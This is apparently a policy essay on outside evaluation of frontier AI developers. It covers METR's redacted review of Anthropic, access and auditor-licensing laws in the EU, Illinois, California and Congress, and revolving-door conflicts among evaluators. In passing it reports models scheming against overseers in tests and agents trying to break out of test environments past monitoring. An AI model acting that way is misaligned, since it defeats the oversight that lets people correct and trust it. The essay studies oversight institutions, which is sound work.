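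METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk, according to the opening statement of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

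Readers can examine some of the remaining evidence. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that progress had hardly accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. To settle on a figure near two, she has to give some weight to METR's judgement of material she can't see.

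Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and worsen the risks that concern METR. He added that the project began before the embedding pledge and is separate from it.

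This argument is plausible but also very convenient for Anthropic, since the same facts would help its competitors commercially. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. It is also unclear which conclusion would serve Anthropic's interests, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress may attract investors but alarm regulators.

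METR's right to describe the redactions partly makes up for this. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR found that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

METR's control over its own conclusions still proved valuable. Anthropic's public report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher true figure seemed plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated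 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had controlled the conclusions as well as the evidence, the public might never have learned of the disagreement.

How much a conclusion without its evidence should persuade anyone depends on how far they trust the evaluator. Suppose that a reader gives an alarming claim a 50% chance of being true, and believes that the evaluator would report it in 90% of cases where it was true and 20% of cases where it was false. After reading the report, she should put the chance at

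0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

A more suspicious reader might think that the evaluator's convictions or ties would lead it to report the claim in 60% of cases where it was false. By the same calculation, that reader should put the chance that the claim is true at only 60%. If both readers could inspect the evidence, they would have less need to agree about the evaluator. Redaction therefore makes independence in appearance more important, because it removes the main alternative to trusting the evaluator.

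Financial auditors also keep most of their working papers private, but investors rely on their opinions because auditors apply detailed accounting rules, so readers know what an opinion means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She concludes that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. METR's experience supports her conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A wider group of experts would be most useful in such cases, but the redactions prevented them from examining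 the evidence.

Cotra's argument is stronger for evidence about risk, such as the results of safety tests, than for methods that would help a competitor build a more dangerous model. For methods, a developer could let a second evaluator read the full evidence under the same duty of confidentiality and publish whether it agreed with the first. Redactions could also expire after a fixed period, since the details of a method lose their value once competitors have worked it out themselves.

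METR's newer agreement with Anthropic limits redactions to narrow categories, which, according to UA.News, include details of model architecture. It is unclear how much of the November evidence METR could have published under those terms. An account of how Anthropic trains its models faster might mention their architecture often, and if Anthropic interprets the category broadly, METR can object publicly but cannot publish the redacted evidence.

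## Access required by law and the licensing of evaluators

METR's team can stay inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. A law could take that decision away from the developer by requiring access. The European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on outside evaluation of AI, and a bill in the US Congress would go further than either state. These laws differ greatly in how hard they make it for a developer to refuse access.

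### Five tests of binding access

For access to be binding, a law has to do five things:

1. Impose a duty on the developer to admit the evaluator, and state what she may see.
2. Name who holds the right, so that someone in particular can demand access and complain about a refusal.
3. Set a deadline.
4. Attach a penalty that costs the developer more than it would gain by refusing.
5. Protect people from retaliation, both the evaluator who reports a bad finding and the employee who helps her.

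A developer can get around a law that lacks any of these. Suppose a law entitles an evaluator to a model's training records but sets no deadline. Without refusing the request, the developer could take three months to prepare the records and release the model after two months.

The size of the penalty matters because refusing access pays when

G > q × F

where G is what the developer gains by keeping the evaluator out, q is the chance that it has to pay the fine, and F is the fine. If avoiding a delayed release is worth $50 million to a developer, a fine of $1 million won't deter it even if the fine is certain. Many companies would obey the law anyway, and a refusal would bring bad publicity, but a fine this small works more like a fee.

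Protection from retaliation is easy to overlook. An evaluator may have secure access this year while the developer remains free to hire someone else next year.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to passing all five tests. It regulates general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on the most capable ones because of their "systemic risk", the danger of large-scale harm. Article 92 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a model if it can't tell from the documents it has obtained whether the company is complying with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can use its own AI Office for these evaluations or appoint independent experts.

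The developer neither chooses nor hires the people who examine its model. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. Each request must set a deadline and state the fine for refusing, which can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

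The Act also protects reasonably well against retaliation. The EU's whistleblowing directive covers people who report breaches of the Act, and a developer can't punish the experts by dropping them, because the Commission appointed them. After a bad finding, the Commission can use Article 93 to make the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The main weakness of Article 92 is that it lets the Commission investigate but does not set up regular tests. The Commission might rarely use this power, and it could not fine the developers of these models before 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge by. Before requesting access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could clear up a misunderstanding or cause delay. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings, so the public might learn nothing from even an excellent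 evaluation.

The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers routine testing. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip the external test if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A company that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

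Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluator and makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could decide that no applicant was good enough. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but a rejected evaluator has no right of access.

The Code is better on retaliation, and it protects critics whom a developer would never have hired. After release, signatories must give a number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who test responsibly, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

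### Illinois: checking a company against its own plan

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan, called a framework, for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2028, the developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed the framework and the Act's related disclosure rules.

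The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. But the audit provision does not mention staff interviews or direct access to models, and it sets no deadline for handing over the materials. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking.

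The auditor's report must describe any serious departure from the framework and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. The audit provision entitles the state's attorney general only to the redacted version.

A company that departs from its framework breaks the law, so a bad audit can lead to a penalty. According to Latham & Watkins, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue.

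According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations in good faith. The auditor has no similar protection, since the developer can hire another the next year.

The more basic limit is that the audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for three months and sometimes stops after two, while another promises a week of testing and always completes it. The first would get the worse audit, although its models were better tested. This gives companies a reason to promise less, but the framework is public, so a vague or weak one would at least attract criticism.

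### California: approved auditors without compulsory audits

California has done the opposite, setting rules for auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Its SB 813, signed in September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to verify the safety of AI systems. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how IVOs may apply and what they must show. It also says that no developer has to engage one, so SB 813 creates no access by the five tests.

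A developer that does engage an IVO would choose which one and could pay it "at reasonable market rates", so long as the payment did not depend on the result. Their contract would determine what the IVO could see. A bad finding would have no automatic consequence, though a court could consider the audit if someone later sued the developer for harm.

Earlier versions would have given these bodies more influence. In the drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a private organisation chosen by the attorney general could have certified models and withdrawn the certificate. In a lawsuit, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption removed a strong reason to be audited, but it was probably the right decision. If a certificate can save a developer hundreds of millions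 of dollars in court, the developer will pay well for one that is easy to obtain.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. The public will be able to use it to report misconduct by auditors, according to CalMatters. The register could make it harder for an auditor to hide a record of leniency. An earlier state law already lets employees responsible for safety at large developers in California sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

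### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The second bill combines compulsory assessment with licensed assessors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

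The bill would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, so these larger developers could not pass by promising little, as a company can in Illinois.

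An IVO could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff, access to systems and any other information it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect its secrets. The assessment would cover models that a company uses only internally. Transluce may test such models at OpenAI but may not write about them. The deadline is the vaguest part, because the bill requires "timely" access without specifying a number of days.

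At least every six months, the IVO would send its report simultaneously to the developer and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer could argue over earlier drafts but could not get the final report changed before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the IVO would have seven more to say whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish it with redactions. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The bill doesn't give the IVO the same right, though the IVO would know best what the developer had removed.

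Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. That is less than 2% of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, but a six-month refusal could cost about $180 million. The bill is weaker on retaliation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers all nine sections and describes no protection for employees who speak to an IVO. The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with another licensed one.

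| Law | Duty to admit | Who holds the right | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Model and source code | The Commission and its experts | Set in each request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Whistleblowers; the developer can't replace the experts |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Reasonably necessary" materials | An auditor the developer hires | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Employees only |
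| California SB 813 | None | Nobody | None | None | None in this law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Records, staff and systems | A licensed IVO the developer hires | "Timely" | $1 million a day | None in the sponsors' summary |

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one the bill targets. A single set of rules would be easier for everyone to apply, but Illinois's audits are already law and would cover any frontier developer above the law's revenue threshold. If Congress blocked them and the Under Secretary was slow to license IVOs, the largest developers would face only the yearly audit against their own frameworks, because their duty to retain an IVO would not begin until a year after the first suitable licence.

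### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 promises evaluation but commits companies to little. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company chooses its own auditor, sets the auditor's payment and access by contract, and breaks no law if it ignores a bad finding or abandons the arrangement.

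The accord's defenders could say it took effect at once, while Illinois's audits begin in 2028. It also gave OpenAI a reason to announce its embedded assessments, which will probably produce useful findings. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation could weaken independent verification, because the public may not distinguish an auditor with legal powers from one without them. A developer could tell customers it had been "independently audited" in either case.

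### Gaining and losing a licence

Licensing is supposed to help the public identify qualified auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would recommend and check corrections, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. California's agency must consider similar matters, including technical expertise and the handling of conflicts of interest.

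An IVO probably cannot be fully independent of an industry that pays it. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to regulations, which would also require IVOs to disclose their funding. Limiting the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one developer would help, but few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so a strict limit might leave some IVOs without enough clients.

California's agency can suspend or terminate a designation for conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity, among other failings. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if an IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the required safety standard, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended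 an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to act.

The threat of license revocation raises L in the inequality B > d × L, which compares the reward for softening a finding with the expected loss. The threat may also make IVOs too cautious. An IVO that recommended 200 corrections could later point to whichever one turned out to matter, but the developer might not be able to tell which were urgent.

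The bill would also lower L by making a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is good reason for some immunity, because a small non-profit could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and might decline the work if it faced one. But fear of lawsuits helped keep financial auditors strict with large clients, and the bill would protect careless IVOs as well as careful ones.

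Asking an IVO to recommend corrections creates another difficulty. Six months later, the same IVO would assess whether a framework it had helped design was adequate, which comes close to auditing its own work. Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO describe the problem and the evidence that would show it had been fixed, and would forbid it to sell advice to companies it evaluates. The developer would work out the solution. This division of labour is better, though an IVO with a good idea should be free to mention it.

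Kalkar and colleagues also want the licensing body to keep checking IVOs' work. It would inspect some assessments at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew a credible complaint. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to pay for further testing, and one with serious or repeated failures could not take new work. The licensing body would not conduct evaluations itself, because it would then compete with the bodies it supervised.

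Each licence would cover a particular kind of work. An organisation licensed to assess AI tutors in schools, for example, would not automatically be licensed to assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A buyer would learn much less from a general licence, because almost no evaluator is equally good at biology, computer security and corporate governance.

Disputes over access would go to an arbitrator whose decision was final and binding. A company that objected to a request could propose a different way to supply the evidence, as online platforms can when researchers request data under the EU's Digital Services Act. If the company still didn't provide it, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This, along with a deadline for the arbitrator, would fix the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act's access rules.

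### Choosing the most lenient verifier

Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed body. According to Kalkar and colleagues, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one government-recognized agency would go to another that would give it.

More competition can make this worse. Suppose that five IVOs hold licences, and that each has a 20% chance of passing a developer that ought to fail. If somebody assigned one at random, the developer would pass 20% of the time. If the developer could tell in advance which IVOs would pass it, and those chances were independent, it would find at least one willing IVO with a probability of

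1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

With ten IVOs the figure would be 89%. In practice a developer can't predict an assessment perfectly, but it can read an IVO's earlier reports, study its methods and meet its staff.

The standard in the FRONTIER Act leaves plenty of room for such differences, because an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model is worth $20 billion to society, an IVO that puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1% would calculate an expected harm of $10 billion and pass it, while one that puts the chance at 3% would calculate $30 billion and fail it. Nobody has a method that would show which estimate is right, and both IVOs could defend theirs honestly.

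Supporters of the bill think competition will improve the verifiers. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing bodies that can refine their methods, and for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Competition improves products when buyers want better ones, but developers may want a quick and friendly assessment. Catastrophes are also so rare that a poor IVO could keep its licence for years before one exposed it.

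The bill's provision for extra assessments is a better answer. The Under Secretary could order one at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. If the Under Secretary ordered them at random, they would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, where a second team repeated some of the auditors' readings. An IVO would take more care with its assessments if it expected its findings to be checked.

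The surest remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose the IVO, as Kalkar and colleagues propose alongside their compulsory fund. Congress could add this to the bill with little change to the rest. If developers kept the choice, a fixed term of several years, with dismissal only for a proven conflict of interest or incompetence, would at least stop them from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

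### Licences as a barrier to small evaluators

Meeting each condition for a licence costs money. An applicant may need a lawyer, secure offices, a conflict-of-interest policy and staff to write regular reports, all before it earns anything. A large consulting firm already has most of these, while a non-profit with eight researchers does not. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms by keeping newcomers out.

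If the licence went mainly to big firms, the public might lose some of the most capable critics. Kalkar and colleagues report that Bogen and her co-authors at CDT already fear a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same view of AI's risks. A short list of approved firms could make that worse.

The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work. For example, SecureBio could run the biology tests while a larger organisation held the licence. But subcontractors would have to meet the same obligations for their part of the work, and the licence holder would control the report. If the licence holder softened SecureBio's finding, SecureBio would need a right to publish its own version, and the bill does not provide that right.

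Licences for particular kinds of work would help more, because a small group could qualify in the one field it knew well. Kalkar and colleagues would also adjust the requirements to an organisation's size, so that a small IVO might need written procedures and declarations of interest but no compliance department. Security requirements are an exception, because the harm a stolen model could do does not depend on the size of the evaluator it was stolen from. Small groups may therefore need to work on the developer's premises or in shared secure facilities.

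Illinois avoids this problem because it has no licence, but it has a different one. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the state has ordered an audit from "a profession that does not exist". The law asks for "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed standards for auditing frontier AI. The objection is fair, but less damaging than it would be if the law required a verdict on safety, because an experienced auditor working with AI specialists can check whether a company followed its own plan. Developers also have until 2028, and guaranteed demand helps persuade people to enter a new profession.

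### Findings that nobody has to act on

Miranda Bogen, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta and now directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, said in an interview quoted by Broadband Breakfast that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Evidence from Gujarat supports her view, since honest audits there did little to change factories that faced no penalty.

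Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or up to 90 days under a renewable final order. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day.

Most bad findings will be less serious. An IVO might report that a company's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to break out of a test environment, which is alarming but may not amount to an imminent catastrophe. The developer would have to respond in writing, and the IVO would say whether the response was adequate. If it was not, the developer would have to fix the problem only in circumstances that the bill leaves to future regulations. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, that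 bill would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk.

Kalkar and colleagues base their design on the principle that verifiers should supply evidence and leave decisions to others. They expect regulators, courts, insurers and customers to act on the findings. An advantage is that no private body could ban a product. But the design works only if somebody with authority is ready to act, and customers may not be able to judge a redacted report. The EU can order a company to reduce a particular risk, which is an intermediate step between a written reply and a ban. An American law could give the Under Secretary a similar power.

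Even a law with such powers would miss many harms. Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident that falls into one of a few listed categories. A model whose bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time would fall outside the definition. CDT's paper similarly criticizes the industry's proposals, which mostly concern catastrophes and may overlook harm to civil rights.

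### Private or public verifiers

All the American laws rely on private auditors. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing them keeps the rules flexible, because Congress does not have to write technical standards into law and amend them as models change. Private bodies can also pay market salaries, and the government can withdraw the licence of one that does poor work much more easily than it can close and replace a failing agency.

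These are good arguments against fixing test methods in a statute, but they don't show that the verifier has to be private. A public institute can change its methods too. It would have no client to please and, if a law gave it the right of access, no developer could replace it. Its weaknesses are pay, staff numbers and the influence of politicians, who may want a domestic company to succeed or may dislike what the institute reports.

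The two are also easy to combine. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) in which respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. Article 92 of the EU's Act suggests a sensible model, in which a public authority holds the right of access and chooses the examiners, who can be private experts. An American version could keep the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs for regular assessments and have the Under Secretary assign them. CAISI, the federal testing institute, could repeat a sample of their work.

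## Movement of staff between evaluators and AI companies

Even if a law requires a developer to admit an evaluator and a public authority chooses which one, the people who write the report have their own careers to consider. Some used to work for the company they are examining, and others would like to work there. Movement between overseers and the companies they oversee is often called the revolving door. It can help or harm an evaluation, depending partly on which direction people move.

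### Arriving, leaving and going back

Someone who moves from an AI developer to an evaluator brings skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. She may also bring loyalty, because her friends did the work she now judges and their choices still seem sensible to her.

An evaluator who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it. While a company is private, it usually controls when shareholders can sell, which gives it some power over former employees. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and abandoned the practice, but a former employee who now writes reports about a developer would still have good reason to worry that criticising it could put her shares at risk.

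An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer may soften her findings before she leaves. If she takes the job, her old team loses her knowledge, and the developer gains someone who knows how the team designs its tests and perhaps some of the secret questions. She might then help build models that do well on those tests, even without meaning to cheat. But the developer's own safety team also gains someone good at finding flaws.

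Evaluation staff who expect to return to an AI company are the greatest worry. Old loyalties, shares and a future job all give an engineer on a year's leave from a developer reason to favour that company.

### What a hoped-for job is worth

In the inequality B > d × L, under which softening a finding pays, a hoped-for job adds to B, the benefit of pleasing the developer. The amount it adds is

B from the job = (m − h) × V

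where m is the chance of getting the job after a mild report, h is the chance after a harsh one, and V is how much more the job is worth to the evaluator than her present one. Suppose that a developer would pay her $450,000 a year more than she earns now, and that she would stay for three years, so V is $1.35 million. If a harsh report would cut her chance of an offer from 40% to 20%, the job adds 0.2 × $1.35 million, or $270,000, to B.

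Suppose she also owns $2 million of the developer's shares, and a harsh report would lower their price by 1%, so she would lose $20,000. On these invented figures, the job matters more than ten times as much as the shares. Yet on a disclosure form she would probably have to list the shares and not her hopes of a job. If the report could delay a stock market listing and cut the share price by 15%, the shares would matter slightly more than the job.

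However, h may be larger than m, because a developer that wants people who can find flaws might be more likely to hire someone whose report found a serious one. Economists have developed this idea into a rival hypothesis about the revolving door.

| | Staff go easy on future employers | Staff work harder to show their skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer rewards | Goodwill | Ability |
| Effect of the hoped-for job on B | Raises it | Lowers it |
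| Expected behaviour before leaving | Milder findings about the likely employer | More accurate or tougher findings |
| What a ban on moving would do | Remove a source of bias | Remove a reason to do good work |

### Credit analysts and government lawyers

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings of those companies with another agency's, because a rating may also rise when a company's finances improve. If the two agencies had long agreed and only the departing analyst's rating rose before she left, better finances could not easily explain the gap.

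One study found that credit rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so they do not seem to have been generous raters in general. Market measures of the hiring companies' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Moody's analysts who rated securities built from pooled debts. Those who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. However, they were no more accurate on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten (arranged to sell to investors).

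Government lawyers also seem to have behaved more as the second hypothesis predicts. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher. However, the study could not rule out leniency among some groups of lawyers.

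None of these studies assigned people to careers at random. Tough lawyers may have won private jobs because they were good at their work, rather than because they worked harder in the hope of getting one. The results can still be reconciled, because leniency appears mainly where the future employer is the subject of the report or has a stake in it. A company gains directly when an analyst overrates it, while a law firm loses nothing when the SEC is tough on someone else, and may gain clients. Most of the securities in Kempf's study had no connection with the bank that later hired the analyst.

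An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the developer she is testing is in the same position as the analysts who rated their future employers, and few other employers would pay her as much. An inflated credit rating is exposed when the borrower defaults, but a flaw that she missed in an AI model may never be traced back to her report. The study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia is therefore probably the best guide of the three, though the head of a developer's safety team might still prefer to hire an evaluator who had exposed flaws in the company's models.

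### Moves in AI evaluation

Several leaders of evaluation bodies previously worked at AI companies. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI. By contrast, Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director in October 2025, had been head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025).

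METR lists its staff by name on its website but does not give their earlier employers. At least two have worked for developers that METR examines. Joe Benton was the lead author of a 2024 Anthropic paper on testing whether models could sabotage their users' work. Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI until 2025, and Wired reported that he left because he felt its economic research was turning into advocacy. Former employees may stay loyal to a developer, but some leave as critics, and the developer could reasonably ask whether they will judge it fairly.

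Staff have also moved from evaluators to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on whether overseers can rely on the reasoning that models write out, had two joint lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was then at the UK institute, after working at Anthropic, and Balesni was at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026 for what it said was mishandling sensitive information, while they said the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

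Balesni's career somewhat supports the hypothesis that developers reward skill. In 2024 he co-wrote an Apollo paper which reported that o1, then OpenAI's newest model, would scheme against its overseers in some tests. OpenAI still hired him. But one case is weak evidence of how often a critical report keeps somebody from being hired, since rejected candidates rarely announce it.

Developers also recruit outside experts who might otherwise advise or criticise evaluators. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was one of many co-authors on Brundage and colleagues' proposal for auditing frontier developers, which calls for cooling-off periods between industry and audit roles. Five months later he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He broke no rule, since he was not an auditor and the paper notes that its co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

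In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), an edition of the Transformer newsletter, Celia Ford discusses Ball's move and those of several economists and philosophers who had joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind. She compares them to regulators who pass through the revolving door, and argues that people who merely think they have a good chance of such a job could be affected in a similar way. She also suggests that access tempts these experts even more than money, because they can't see the most important work from outside. If she is right, evaluators would be less tempted to leave if they had employee-level access. This access would lower V in the formula, because an evaluator who could already read the training code would gain less by joining the company.

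No systematic count of moves between AI evaluators and developers appears to exist. The cases above show that people move in both directions, but not how often. A useful count would include everyone who had worked for an evaluator, including those who stayed or left for a university, and record which companies they had examined. METR and similar evaluators could provide most of this information by publishing their staff's previous employers and, with permission, the next employers of those who leave.

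### What the conflict policies cover

METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessment reports. This is sensible for an organisation that needs people from industry, and readers can allow for conflicts they know about. But they can't easily tell how much allowance to make, and a dozen disclosed conflicts might leave them with no one whose judgement they trust.

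Apollo Research's more specific policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), requires anyone considered to have a financial interest in an organisation to recuse themselves from evaluating it. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rule on investments has become more important since January 2026, when Apollo began changing from a non-profit project into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that can take investors. The effect of the recusal rule depends largely on who decides what counts as a financial interest. A shareholding clearly counts, but it is harder to say whether an informal lunch with a recruiter does.

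Transluce's *Governance* page links to the group's independence policy and to the AEF-1 standard, which includes a check on evaluators' employment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is lax about family ties.

To show what could be missed, he invents Andy, a founder of an AI company. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. During an evaluation, the sister offers Andy a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up, and he writes a favourable report.

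Bak-Coleman considers the evaluators captured. No real case on record looks much like Andy's, but each gap his case exposes is easy to close. An evaluator could ask its staff about the past three years instead of only the present, include spouses and close relatives, and require anyone who begins talking to a developer about a job to say so within a day. That person would then leave the developer's evaluation until the talks ended. Under these rules, Andy would have had to declare the offer before he wrote his report.

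An offer to buy the whole evaluator is harder to handle than a job offer to one employee, because it affects all the staff at once and leaves nobody to take over the evaluation. OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying Goodfire, its assessor, which shows the problem is real. A developer could remove the temptation by promising not to buy an assessor during its work or for two years afterwards.

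### Protecting secrets or protecting judgement

Developers have a different concern about staff movement. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators who work inside their offices will carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

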